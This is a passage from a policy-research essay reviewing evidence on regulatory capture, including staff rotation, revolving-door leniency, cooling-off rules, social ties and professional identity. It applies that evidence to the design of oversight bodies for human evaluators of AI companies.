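*Managing Turnover* describes a planned experiment and contains no results. Heinzel and Tobin propose to show World Bank staff four imaginary projects, each of which has just lost its team leader, and to vary at random whether the departure was planned, how good the handover was, and how well the successor knows the region. Staff then judge whether each project will succeed. Their answers should show which kinds of departure experienced staff consider most harmful to a project. Because every imaginary project loses its leader, the experiment will not show how much harm rotation does compared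 with leaving people in place. It also will not measure how much favoritism rotation prevents.

### Rotation as reward and punishment

Customs services rotate staff to prevent corruption. In 2016, 13 of 20 countries told a G20 working group that they did so. *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a literature review by the Norwegian anti-corruption centre U4, found only thin evidence that it works. Most of the support comes from economic models and laboratory games like Abbink's. In Kenya, 70% of 107 people working in customs agreed that rotation had increased revenue. Moldova's customs service reported that after it moved 80% of the staff at one office in 2002, the office collected more in a week than in the previous month. But the service was reporting on a move it had ordered itself, and one week at one office may not be typical.

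Corrupt networks can also adapt to rotation. In Serbia during the 1990s, they were strong enough to follow officers to new border crossings. In a model by the economist Güzin Bayar, rotation makes it too expensive for each trader to befriend every new officer, so a permanent broker does it for all of them and charges a commission. Corruption can then rise, unless officers move too often for the broker to keep up. A consultancy that prepared several AI companies for their evaluations could become a similar broker.

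The more serious danger is that rotation gives someone the power to assign posts, and that person can be bribed. In Benin, customs officers paid bribes to get posts where they could collect more bribes, then took more bribes to recover what they had paid. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold criminal groups the secret rotation schedule, which showed which officers would be working where.

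Managers can also use transfers against their own staff. Some border agencies in the EU move officers as a penalty for petty corruption. This sends the suspect to a new place and makes transfers look like a disgrace to everyone else. Most participants in a study of the Turkish national police thought superiors often applied rotation unfairly. One got a fake medical report to avoid a posting he saw as a politically motivated demotion. Romania repealed compulsory rotation for sensitive posts in 2016, partly because people associated it with punishment under communism. U4 also cites the argument that corrupt senior officials could use rotation to get rid of subordinates who refuse to take part in the corruption.

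A director at an AI institute who wanted to remove an awkward evaluator, as audit firms removed the Enron and Xerox partners, could use a rotation rule to present the move as routine. Setting a fixed date for each move, and announcing it when the evaluator starts, would make an early transfer conspicuous. Choosing the next assignment by lottery would prevent managers from using postings to reward or punish evaluators.

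### Written records, overlap and staggered terms

Planned departures let an organisation prepare, for example by arranging access for new staff. When El Salvador rotated its customs staff without enough planning, people arrived without the access they needed, which caused widespread delays. A new AI evaluator without working credentials for the company's systems would also lose time, and the company itself would probably issue those credentials.

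Written records can pass on test code and past results, but they are worse at preserving what Heinzel and Tobin call tacit knowledge, which people pick up through experience and relationships. An evaluator may have learned, for example, which engineer will give a straight answer. Outgoing and incoming evaluators need a period of overlap to pass this knowledge on, as audit partners at large American clients appear to have. If a lottery chooses the successor, it has to be held early enough to allow that overlap.

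Staggered appointments keep an oversight board from losing all its experienced members at once and make it harder for one government to fill every seat. Suppose a board has nine members on single nine-year terms. If all the terms start together, the whole board is replaced by newcomers every nine years, and one government appoints them all. If one term ends each year, the members have served about four and a half years on average at any time, and a government that lasts four years fills only four seats. Shorter terms weaken this protection. On a board of five with staggered five-year terms, the same government would fill four seats.

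Terms stay staggered only if members serve them in full. If three of the nine members resign in one year and their replacements all receive full terms, those three terms will later expire together. Giving replacements only the remainder of the original term keeps the dates apart, but a two-year remainder on a difficult technical board may not attract good candidates. One solution is to let someone who has served a short remainder then take one full term. That brings back a reappointment decision for those few members, so someone other than the companies and the minister should make it.

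## What career records show about the revolving door

Economic models predict that overseers who hope for a job at a company will either be lenient toward it or, as Che argued, be more eager to show their skill. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes an interview in which the former congressman Barney Frank said that criticising a company and then hoping for a job there "goes against what we know about human nature".

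Comparing overseers who left for industry with those who stayed doesn't settle whether the prospect of an industry job changes their decisions, because ambitious people may be both tougher at work and more likely to leave regardless. A better comparison is between how the same overseer treated the company that later hired them and similar companies that did not. Even this can mislead, because an overseer who honestly admires a company may approve its products and then join it. Ideally, researchers would also study an event that changed the value of outside jobs but not the merits of the cases, such as a hiring boom or a new restriction, and check afterwards whether the decisions were right.

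### Leniency toward future employers

The US patent office comes close to this ideal. It sends each application to a small specialist unit, where it goes to an examiner more or less at random. The examiner decides largely alone, since supervisors must approve the decision but rarely examine it closely. The name of the law firm that filed the application appears prominently on the office's letters. Many examiners leave for such firms after a few years. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000.

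In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about a million decisions by patent examiners from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners' later employers. They compared each examiner's decisions across law firms, allowing for some firms being more successful than others. The average grant rate was 63%, and examiners' grant rates were 8.5 percentage points higher for the firm that later hired them. In simpler comparisons, the gap was as high as 11.9 points.

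Examiners were also generous to firms that might have hired them but didn't. Grant rates were 5.0 points higher for firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that an examiner who wants to live in Chicago can't know which firm there will have a vacancy, and so avoids annoying any of them. For firms that did hire the examiner, the gap averaged 16 points in years of strong private job growth and 7.4 points in weak years. Examiners who later left the patent office also favored firms near the universities where they had studied, while those who stayed did not. They had chosen their universities before they saw any applications, so admiration for a firm's work can't explain that preference.

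The extra patents were weaker. Later patents cited them 21–27% less often than the same examiners' other grants, which also makes it unlikely that examiners granted them because they understood these firms' applications better.

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, have a similar problem when their analysts join companies they rate. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark for an unbiased rating. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before moving, but Cornaggia and colleagues found no evidence that they inflated anyone else's. The effect was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. Analysts close to a move may already know which company to please, which could explain why they did not also favor other companies, as patent examiners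 did.

Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, also found leniency among federal prosecutors. Those who later left for private practice treated corporate defendants more gently than those who stayed, most clearly when a large law firm was involved. The two groups may simply have differed in temperament, but the link with large firms makes that less likely, since a mild prosecutor would presumably be mild to everyone. The data leave out cases where a prosecutor charged an executive and let the company go, so that kind of leniency would not show up.

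### Where job prospects seem to encourage effort

The best-known evidence that the revolving door encourages effort comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC tended to be more aggressive in referring cases for criminal prosecution or naming chief executives as defendants, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). deHaan and colleagues concluded that the evidence overall supported the effort explanation, although they also found some signs of leniency.

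A law firm that defends companies against the SEC has good reason to hire an SEC lawyer who was hard to beat. It also loses nothing when the SEC is tough on a client, and may earn more in fees. Zheng's *The revolving door* theorizes that strict regulation expands the market for people who can help companies cope with it. If so, regulators may enforce rules aggressively partly to create future business for themselves, and this may not be the enforcement the public most needs. An AI regulator who plans to become a consultant might similarly prefer complicated rules to effective ones.

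The SEC study also does not cover what happened before a case reached court, so it leaves out any investigations that lawyers quietly dropped. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) examines when bank regulators change jobs, using online CVs from more than 35,000 current and former regulators. About 10% moved between regulation and industry in either direction each year (Cochrane, 2014). Moves into and out of regulation were both more common when enforcement in a state was intense. Lucca and colleagues take this as evidence for "regulatory schooling", in which regulators learn skills that banks will pay for, and against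 the idea that regulators trade favors for jobs.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because an exchange of favors could also lead to more hiring in strict periods, when a softened finding is worth more to a bank. The CVs record where people worked but not how they treated any particular bank.

Financial firms that hire former regulators seem to use their expertise. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied executives at US financial firms from 2001 to 2015, when the number of top executives with regulatory experience rose by 24% per firm. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry. In the following quarter, measures of the firm's risk fell significantly and its risk management increased, especially if the new executive came from an agency that supervises banks' safety. These changes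 in risk suggest that firms were hiring for expertise. The share price gains could reflect either expertise or influence, since investors would welcome both, and the results do not show whether the executives had been lenient toward firms while they were regulators.

In 2025, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang reported that officials who moved between government and business oversaw more rules, and more complex ones, and took more enforcement actions than other officials. They take this as a sign that such officials build skill and reputation with a future job in mind. But capable people tend to get both the busier government posts and the better private offers, so the prospect of moving may explain little of the difference.

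Investment banks often hire the analysts who rate their securitized products, which are investments made from bundles of loans. Kempf (2020) found in *The job rating game* that banks hired accurate analysts more often. Accuracy also improved as analysts' chances of getting such a job rose, a result she found using two separate sources of variation in those chances. On average, analysts who left for banks were no worse at rating their future employers' products. However, those ratings began to deteriorate in the analysts' last year at the rating agency Moody's, according to ProMarket's *Revolving Doors in the Private Sector*.

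### When one person can help one likely employer

Kempf's results suggest that leniency and effort can coexist in the same person. The patent examiners who later joined law firms granted patents that attracted 6–9% more citations than their colleagues' did, except when the applicant was a firm they might join. (Tabakovic and Wollmann are cautious about that comparison, since it is between different people.)

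The leniency appears mainly where one person has a lot of say over a decision and can identify an employer who would benefit. Patent examiners fit this description almost perfectly. Credit analysts fit it less well because a committee normally votes on the rating they propose, and the effect among them is small. An SEC trial lawyer works in front of a judge and opposing counsel, and usually opposes a company that is only the client of a possible employer, so the lawyer can show skill more easily than favoritism.

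Some of this pattern may reflect what each study could measure. deHaan and colleagues did not show how SEC lawyers treated clients of the particular firm they later joined. Lucca and colleagues had no records of individual decisions, so they could hardly have found the kind of leniency that Tabakovic and Wollmann found, even if it was there. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by varying how many people make a decision while keeping job prospects the same.

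If it is right, an AI evaluator could show both kinds of behavior within one report. Breaking a company's safeguards in a new way impresses any employer, so the hope of a job would encourage the evaluator to look hard for flaws. Whether those flaws make the model too dangerous to release is a matter of judgment, and a lenient answer pleases the company being evaluated. To keep the benefit of ambition, an oversight body could let evaluators take public credit for their technical findings but have several people make the overall judgment.

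### What cooling-off rules change

Cooling-off rules often fall well short of banning former officials from taking a job. US federal law mainly stops them from trying to influence the people they used to work with, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. One of the law's stricter provisions applies only to officials above a certain basic salary ($172,400 in 2021). For a year after leaving, they may not contact their old agency on a client's behalf about any matter, but they may join the client's law firm the day after they leave and advise behind the scenes.

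Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, checked whether officials hold down their own pay to escape this rule. In about 22 million annual payroll records from 2004 to 2021, they found unusual clusters of salaries just below the limit at 33 of 166 agencies. At those agencies, about half of the staff who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the limit stayed under it, giving up as much as $6,400 a year. No such cluster appeared at the SEC until its exemption from the rule ended in 2014.

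The officials who stayed under the limit did so by turning down promotions or accepting smaller raises as they approached it. Until then, they had outperformed their colleagues. Those who left government were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists, so the rule missed many of the people it was most meant to cover. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behavior in Congress, where a one-year restriction on lobbying applied to staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary. A cooling-off rule for AI evaluators would be harder to avoid if it depended on which companies they had examined instead of on rank or pay.

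The change at the SEC also allows a rare test of whether a cooling-off rule affects conduct. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared enforcement attorneys paid slightly above the limit with those paid slightly below it, between 2010 and 2017. The two groups' enforcement records did not differ significantly before the rule applied. Afterwards, the attorneys above the limit, whose outside prospects had worsened, brought more cases than those below it and were more likely to pursue fraud and to file cases that the defendant contested.

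Kalmenovitz and colleagues read this as evidence that the prospect of outside jobs had made attorneys lenient. It may instead reflect which attorneys stayed above the limit. The share of sampled attorneys below it rose from 64% before the change to 94% afterwards. Those who remained above had passed up an easy way to protect their outside prospects, perhaps because they meant to stay at the SEC. Such committed career staff might have brought more cases under any rule.

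This result and deHaan's also measure different things. An attorney who started fewer cases to avoid making enemies, but fought hard in the few that reached court, would look lenient in one study and aggressive in the other.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues built a model of officials who weigh government pay against a future private job, and fitted it to the payroll data to estimate the effects of untried rules.

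| Change from the current one-year restriction | Leniency | Supply of people willing to work in government |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction lasts two years | 0.5% lower | 0.13% lower |
| No restriction | 1.7% higher | 0.18% higher |
| Leniency costs officials twice as much, because monitoring is tighter | 50.2% lower | 4.1% lower |

The 50% in the last row comes almost entirely from an assumption, so it is not strong evidence for choosing monitoring over cooling-off periods. In the model, the harm to an official from being lenient rises with the square of the leniency, while the reward rises roughly in proportion to it. Doubling the harm therefore halves the leniency an official chooses, regardless of the payroll data. The effect of better monitoring on leniency in practice is still an open question.

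The small effects of the restriction are easier to believe. Someone who leaves at 35 and retires at 65 has thirty years of private earnings ahead. Losing one of those years reduces the total by about 3%, or less if the person can do useful work behind the scenes during that year.

US states introduced revolving-door restrictions on their public utility commissioners at different times. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) uses these differences in timing to compare electricity prices before and after the restrictions. If commissioners had been going easy on power companies in the hope of being hired by them, prices should have fallen. Industrial prices fell only temporarily, and prices for homes and other businesses did not change.

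Revolving door laws did seem to affect who took office. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise, served shorter terms and were less likely to go on to private employers. States that adopt such laws may differ in other ways that also affect recruitment. But *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) tracked state legislatures as the laws spread and also found changes in who ran. Fewer new candidates came forward, and sitting legislators, who now had less to gain by leaving, ran again more often.

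An AI oversight body probably has more to lose from weaker recruitment than a state legislature does, because it needs rare skills and competes with much better-paid jobs. Even without stricter rules, bank regulators were finding it harder to keep staff. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88% of those who started in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. Regulators with more education tended to leave sooner.

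The SEC also has cooling-off rules that temporarily bar people hired from industry from reviewing a former employer's filings. In *Conflicted Regulators*, a study of SEC reviewers hired from industry, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) argue that these rules are too narrow and too short. They say in McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that old loyalties can extend beyond the former employer and weaken only over several years. The American Accounting Association, by contrast, bars its reviewers from judging work from a former institution for five years. A gap that long would be difficult for a small AI institute, which may have hired someone because they know one company's systems.

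### Short terms and the next job

Without a cooling-off period, a non-renewable term may make overseers more dependent on AI companies than a permanent post would. Suppose an evaluator earns 100, an AI company would pay 160 and the best job elsewhere would pay 80. A permanent evaluator who offends the company loses a possible raise of 60 but keeps the current salary. An evaluator whose term is about to end can't keep that salary, so offending the company means earning 80 instead of 160, a loss of 80.

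Short terms also mean that more of the staff are about to leave at any given time. In the federal payroll data, 9.7% of employees leave each year, so about one in ten is within a year of leaving. On a body with staggered three-year terms, at least one in three would be. The share would be one in five with five-year terms and one in nine with nine-year terms, which is close to the federal rate. If staff become more lenient in their last year, as Kempf's analysts did, a three-year term exposes a third of the body's work to that leniency. Evidence on patent examiners suggests that leniency can start even earlier among people who never planned to stay long.

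The end of a term could also encourage effort, since an evaluator who will soon need a job has a strong reason to do impressive work. This is most likely when many kinds of employer can see the work and want the skill. If only a few AI companies would pay for the skill, the evaluator has to stay on good terms with all of them, and barring evaluators only from working for the company they examined would not solve that. The patent examiners were lenient to a whole neighborhood of possible employers, and an evaluator might likewise want a reputation throughout the AI industry for being easy to work with.

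A cooling-off period that covered the whole industry would be more effective, though it would also deter good candidates. In AI, even one year might matter more than the federal evidence suggests, because an evaluator's knowledge of a model goes out of date so quickly that a company would pay less for it after a year's delay. Evidence from government contracting hints at this. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) mapped the careers of executives at 12,869 firms and found that firms were more likely to win contracts after appointing a regulator who had left government within the past two years. They attribute this to the regulator's knowledge.

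The oversight body could pay evaluators their salary during the restricted year. This would raise the salary bill by a third if terms lasted three years, but by only 11% if they lasted nine. Longer terms would also reduce the number of evaluators looking for work. If terms have to be short, the body could borrow evaluators from universities or other public agencies that guarantee to take them back, so that they would have a salary to return to whatever the companies thought of their reports.

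## Surveys and network studies of overseers' social ties

An overseer who wants no job or favor from a company may still come to share its point of view, often without noticing. Because this involves no deal, rules designed to break up deals may not help.

### How cultural capture works

US bank regulators spent much of the two decades before the 2007–2009 financial crisis loosening rules in ways that banks wanted. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, explains this as cultural capture, which works through identity, status and relationships. Kwak doubts that self-interest fully explains it, since many of the regulators seem to have believed that freer markets were good for the public.

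Identity matters because people favor their own group, even when the group is arbitrary. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had formed the platoons at random. Bank regulators often had the same education as the bankers and could expect to join them one day. In 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank, an employee of the bank's existing regulator told an executive, "No, I'm one of you," after he mistook the employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself.

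Status in one field carries over into others. Experimenters gave some people a "star", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but actually more or less at random, and other players then offered them more money in a bargaining game. Before the financial crisis, finance had wealth, glamor and several Nobel laureates on its side. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a bank's risk model might reasonably defer to famous economists, but agreeing with them was also a way to seem sophisticated.

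People find it unpleasant to disappoint someone they have a relationship with. One study found that supermarket cashiers' speed depended on how fast the colleagues behind them worked, but only if they often shared shifts with those colleagues. Regulators likewise have to keep meeting the people they criticise, and some offshore inspectors had grown up in the same towns as the oil workers they inspected. The most mundane version of this theory, from the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, is that regulators cooperate with firms because they want a quiet life at work.

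Kwak expects these pressures to matter most when an issue is technically complex, when the industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators can share, and when regulators and industry staff are alike and know each other. AI evaluation arguably meets all of these conditions. An evaluator may share the goal of the company's safety team, which makes it easy to forget that the company has other goals.

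Cultural capture is also harder to reverse than bribery. A regulator who helps a company for money would accept a better offer from someone else, but money would not change the views of one who sincerely agrees with the company. The rewards for reporting bad news that Laffont and Tirole recommend would still encourage such a regulator to look harder for problems, but would not change what they consider bad news.

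The theory of cultural capture is very hard to test, partly because regulators also had intellectual reasons for their views, and presidents who favored deregulation appointed many of their superiors. Kwak (2016) concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, noting that it is hard to find data on, for example, how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

### What overseers report about themselves

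Surveys can measure identification, the degree to which overseers feel part of the group they oversee. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, surveyed staff at the two Dutch financial supervisors, the central bank and the markets authority, and analysed 254 replies. Six questions measured identification with the financial sector on a scale from 1 to 7, for example by asking whether criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult. The average was 3.2, a little below the midpoint. Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it more, but the correlation was weak (0.17).

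Veltrop and de Haan's main result is that supervisors who identified with finance performed worse, but this depends on statistical adjustment. The raw correlation was only −0.05, so these supervisors did not report noticeably worse performance overall. The standardised effect is −0.17 after adjustment, mostly because the adjustment accounts for how strongly supervisors identified with their own profession. Supervisors who identified with finance also tended to identify with their profession (a correlation of 0.40), and those who identified with their profession rated their performance higher (0.22). These three correlations are enough to produce an adjusted effect of about −0.16. The result therefore means that, among supervisors equally attached to their profession, those who felt closer to finance reported slightly worse performance.

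The measure of performance is a bigger problem. The survey was anonymous, so Veltrop and de Haan could not match replies to managers' assessments. Instead, they asked each supervisor to guess how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". The answers averaged 6.1 out of 7 and had a correlation of only 0.17 with the supervisors' formal yearly evaluations. The questions also did not cover leniency, so a captured supervisor with a captured boss could honestly report an excellent rating.

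Veltrop and de Haan argue that rotation would not help, because they find no effect of a supervisor's time in the job on identification with finance. But their regression shows a small, statistically significant rise in identification of 0.14 standard deviations for every 5.7 years in the job. This isn't good evidence for rotation either, because the survey recorded how long people had been supervisors but not how long they had dealt with any one bank. Each person also answered only once, so the survey can't show whether anyone's identification changed.

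People who stay may differ from those who leave. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) found that tougher nursing home inspectors in Australia were more likely to quit than softer ones. If an inspectorate loses its tough members, its long-serving staff will look more captured, even if no individual has softened.

Makkai and Braithwaite also found that capture involves three statistically distinct attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems that homes had in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough, while those who hoped to work in it later scored higher on the other two. But neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how tough their actual enforcement was, which suggests that questionnaires may be a poor way to detect capture.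 Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends more on the situation than on a person's history, and they consider it a flawed policy to ban inspectors from coming from or moving to industry jobs.

Surveys of auditors give more consistent results. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, found that auditors who identified more with a client were more willing to accept its preferred accounting treatment. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, found the same among 141 Swedish auditors at smaller firms, and also linked identification to other kinds of poor audit work. In *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, 152 experienced Swedish audit partners imagined negotiating with their largest client, and those who identified with the client were more likely to say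 they would concede or compromise.

Admiration seems to affect auditors' objectivity separately from identification with the client. In a survey of 198 Swedish auditors, Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer (2017) found that auditors were less objective when a client's leaders had an inspiring style, and that identification explained only part of the effect. This fits Kwak's distinction between status and identity, and could matter for evaluators who deal with a charismatic AI founder.

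Caring about a client may be harmless or even helpful. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle distinguish commitment to a client from identification, a feeling of oneness with it, and find that the two have opposite effects on objectivity. An evaluator might therefore want a company's safety work to succeed without judging it leniently, as long as they do not feel like a member of the team.

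All of these surveys ask the same person about both their attitude and their actual or imagined behavior at the same time. A naturally agreeable person may report both feeling close to clients and giving way to them, although neither causes the other. What people say they would do may also poorly predict what they do, as it did for the nursing home inspectors.

Records of actual decisions avoid some of these problems. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reports that new SEC staff were less likely to flag reporting errors at companies audited by their former accounting firm. The staff had never worked for those companies, so they seem to have been loyal to old colleagues or shared methods. Another possible explanation is that they hoped to return to the accounting firm.

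Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, found that 40% of executives on the boards of national bank supervisors had worked in finance. Appointing such people generally had no effect on banks' valuations, capital or growth. However, a bank's value rose briefly when its own former staff joined the board directly responsible for it, evidently because investors expected some benefit. Board members are also several steps away from individual examinations, so these data could miss favoritism by examiners.

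### Auditors and executives from the same university

School ties are useful to researchers because they are on record and normally formed long before the audit. In China, individual auditors sign their reports, so researchers can look up where they studied. Guan, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, compared auditors who had attended the same university as a client's executives with those who had not.

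Connected auditors were more likely to give a favorable opinion, especially when the client was in financial trouble. Their clients were also more likely to revise their earnings downward later. Investors reacted less to the earnings these clients reported, and the auditors earned higher fees. These results look much more like favoritism than like correct opinions based on better information.

*Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members* (He, Pittman and colleagues) examined auditors' ties to the company committee that oversees the audit. Companies with such ties were about 33% less likely to receive a modified opinion, which warns readers of a problem, even though a friendly committee might have supported the auditor against management. Evidence on later corrections and regulatory penalties also suggested worse audits. The effects were generally concentrated where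 the tie was closer or more relevant, such as when the two people came from the same department or the connected member chaired the committee.

*Do alumni relationships between executive directors and auditors matter* (Wang, Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar result from more recent data. Among Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2019, those with alumni ties to their auditors manipulated their earnings more than those without.

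The main weakness of all three studies is that companies choose their auditors. A company with something to hide may look for an auditor from the right university, so part of the difference may come from the company's intentions rather than the auditor's feelings. Wang and colleagues control for lasting differences between companies, but this would not account for a company that chose a friend in the year it needed one. Random assignment of auditors, as in Italy's towns, would allow a cleaner test.

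The results may also depend on the country. He and colleagues cite a Korean study in which ties between auditors and chief executives were associated with better accounts, though again with higher fees. CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing* describes China as a country with weak law enforcement, where personal connections matter a great deal in the economy. Even there, the harm was smaller when the audit firm was large or from another region. Big firms have more reputation to lose, and auditors and executives who live far apart probably see each other less.

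Ordinary staff rotation would not reliably remove a school tie, because the next auditor may have gone to the same university. In their study, He and colleagues suggest moving connected auditors to other clients and disclosing ties to readers of the report. Both would take little effort for an AI oversight body, and METR has already disclosed social ties to companies it evaluates. But the field is so small that a strict ban on ties could exclude almost everyone qualified.

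### Giving overseers a profession of their own

Social embedding gives overseers ties outside the industry. They can still like the people they examine, but the hope is that they will care more about the opinion of another group, such as their own profession.

The Dutch survey offers some support. Among supervisors who identified weakly with their profession (one standard deviation below the average), performance fell by about 0.37 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of identification with finance. Among those who identified strongly with their profession, it fell by only about 0.03. This difference is more reliable than the survey's main result because a general habit of giving high or low answers can't easily produce it. But the most committed supervisors may have rated themselves so close to the top of the scale that there was little room for differences between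 them. Bamber and Iyer likewise found that auditors with a stronger professional identity gave in to clients less.

Veltrop and de Haan recommend introductory programs, follow-up courses and a professional association for supervisors, but they did not test whether any of these would strengthen a supervisor's professional identity. In *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, Bauer draws on social identity theory to argue that even a strong professional identity helps only if the auditor has it in mind while making the decision. A yearly course might therefore help less than asking evaluators to explain each major judgment to colleagues in their own profession.

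The profession an overseer identifies with also matters. Bank supervision is a different profession from banking, but many AI evaluators think of themselves as AI researchers, as do the people they evaluate. Strengthening that shared identity could bring the two groups closer together. To avoid this, an oversight body would need to make evaluation a distinct profession, with its own training, standards and prizes.

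The US Forest Service is the classic example of an agency that built such an identity. In *The Forest Ranger* (1960), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman asked how the agency got its scattered rangers to follow a common policy. They lived far from their superiors, in small communities among ranchers and loggers who wanted things from them. Most had trained at forestry schools, and the agency promoted from within. It gave them detailed manuals, made them keep daily diaries and inspected their work. It also transferred them often, so that they did not settle too deeply in one place and the Forest Service remained their one constant community.

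Kaufman found that rangers mostly followed the agency's policies willingly because they had come to share its values. On this account, transfers both broke up local friendships and strengthened rangers' ties to the agency. Rotation without a strong professional community might only produce isolated newcomers.

Kaufman examined five ranger districts and had no comparison group of rangers who were not transferred, so he could not separate the effect of transfers from that of training or inspection. People who share a strong outlook can also share a bias. Environmentalists later accused the Forest Service of putting timber production ahead of other uses of the forests, and transfers that replaced one timber-minded forester with another would not have corrected that. An AI institute whose evaluators all came from one research community would have the same weakness.

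### Giving public interest groups a seat

Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing outsiders into the relationship between regulator and company instead of changing the overseer. Under their scheme, called tripartism, a public interest group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations with the company, and the power to take violations to court if the regulator does not. Other groups can compete for the seat, which gives the group that holds it a reason to stay honest.

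In the earlier favor game, a softened finding gained the company 10 and left the overseer 4 worse off, and the exchange held when d was 0.76. Suppose the group exposes half of all softened findings and exposure cancels the company's gain. The average gain falls to 5, and the minimum d needed to sustain the exchange rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Since 0.76 is below that threshold, the exchange no longer holds, even if the staff stay the same. The added risk to the overseer from exposure would raise the threshold further.

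A third party may also help against cultural capture, where nobody is hiding anything. An overseer who always hears the same assumptions from the company would have to defend them to someone who disagrees. Occasional criticism is not enough. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that deregulation was making finance less stable. Kwak recounts that senior officials strongly criticised Rajan and that policy did not change. Under tripartism, the critic would attend every meeting and could go to court.

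Few groups can afford to attend every meeting. While US regulators were writing new rules after the financial crisis, the head of one agency counted 475 meetings in five months and estimated that more than 90% were with large institutions or corporations. A group given a seat at an AI oversight body but no funding might likewise leave it empty. Sharing a full evaluation would be dangerous when it describes how to disable a model's safeguards, so the group's representatives would need security checks and duties of confidentiality. They would then spend their days with the evaluators and company staff, under the same social pressures as everyone else.

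### Whether outside ties improve judgment

Outside ties can replace one bias with another. Critics have accused the US Environmental Protection Agency of being captured by environmental groups, although other scholars reject the charge. *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators* (Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura, 2026) found that Democrats outnumbered Republicans four to one among 4,500 SEC staff, and attributes the imbalance to the kind of people who want to work in public service. An AI oversight body that recruited for public spirit could end up similarly one-sided, and companies might then dismiss its findings as political.

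The SEC's lawyers may also have been too close to one side of their profession. Platt (2021), in *The Non-Revolving Door*, looked for movement between the agency and the law firms that sue companies on behalf of investors. None of the enforcement attorneys he identified at the agency in 2015 had left to do such work, and only five of those he identified in 2019 had done it before. Platt suggests that SEC attorneys may have absorbed the defense lawyers' low opinion of investor lawsuits. Career records can't prove that, but they show that a profession that looks independent can have nearly all its ties on one side. An oversight body could map its evaluators' outside ties in the same way before relying on them.

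Distance from a company can also leave overseers less informed. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision as Information Production*, compared US bank examiners' ratings with ratings predicted from public data. The examiners' ratings departed from the predictions by roughly 12% to 20% less when the bank was more than 50 miles away, when the examiners did not visit it, or when its shares were publicly traded. Beyhaghi and colleagues infer that examiners with better access learn things that are not in the public data.

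Some of the ratings' departures from the public data probably reflected the examiner more than the bank. Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that examiners who were tough on one bank tended to be tough on others, and that bad loans later rose where ratings had been unexpectedly lenient. Both information and bias can move a rating away from the public data, and an examiner's closeness to a bank may increase either.

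Inspectors depend on what people choose to tell them. Rickwood and Braithwaite's *Why openness with health inspectors pays*, a study of 410 Australian nursing homes, found that an open flow of information helped inspectors improve the quality of care. Good homes were also more open to begin with, so openness does not fully explain their better care. But an AI evaluator who avoids friendly contact with a company's engineers may never hear about a flaw that a friendlier colleague would have learned about over lunch. Outside ties seem preferable to a ban on friendly contact because they allow these conversations to continue.

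No study has assigned outside ties to overseers at random. People who keep a university post or stay active in a professional body may already be more independent-minded, so comparing them with their colleagues would not show whether the ties make a difference. An oversight body could learn more by offering its evaluators part-time university posts and drawing lots if too many applied. A second team, unaware of who had received a post, could then repeat a sample of both groups' tests and check which group had missed or softened more findings.

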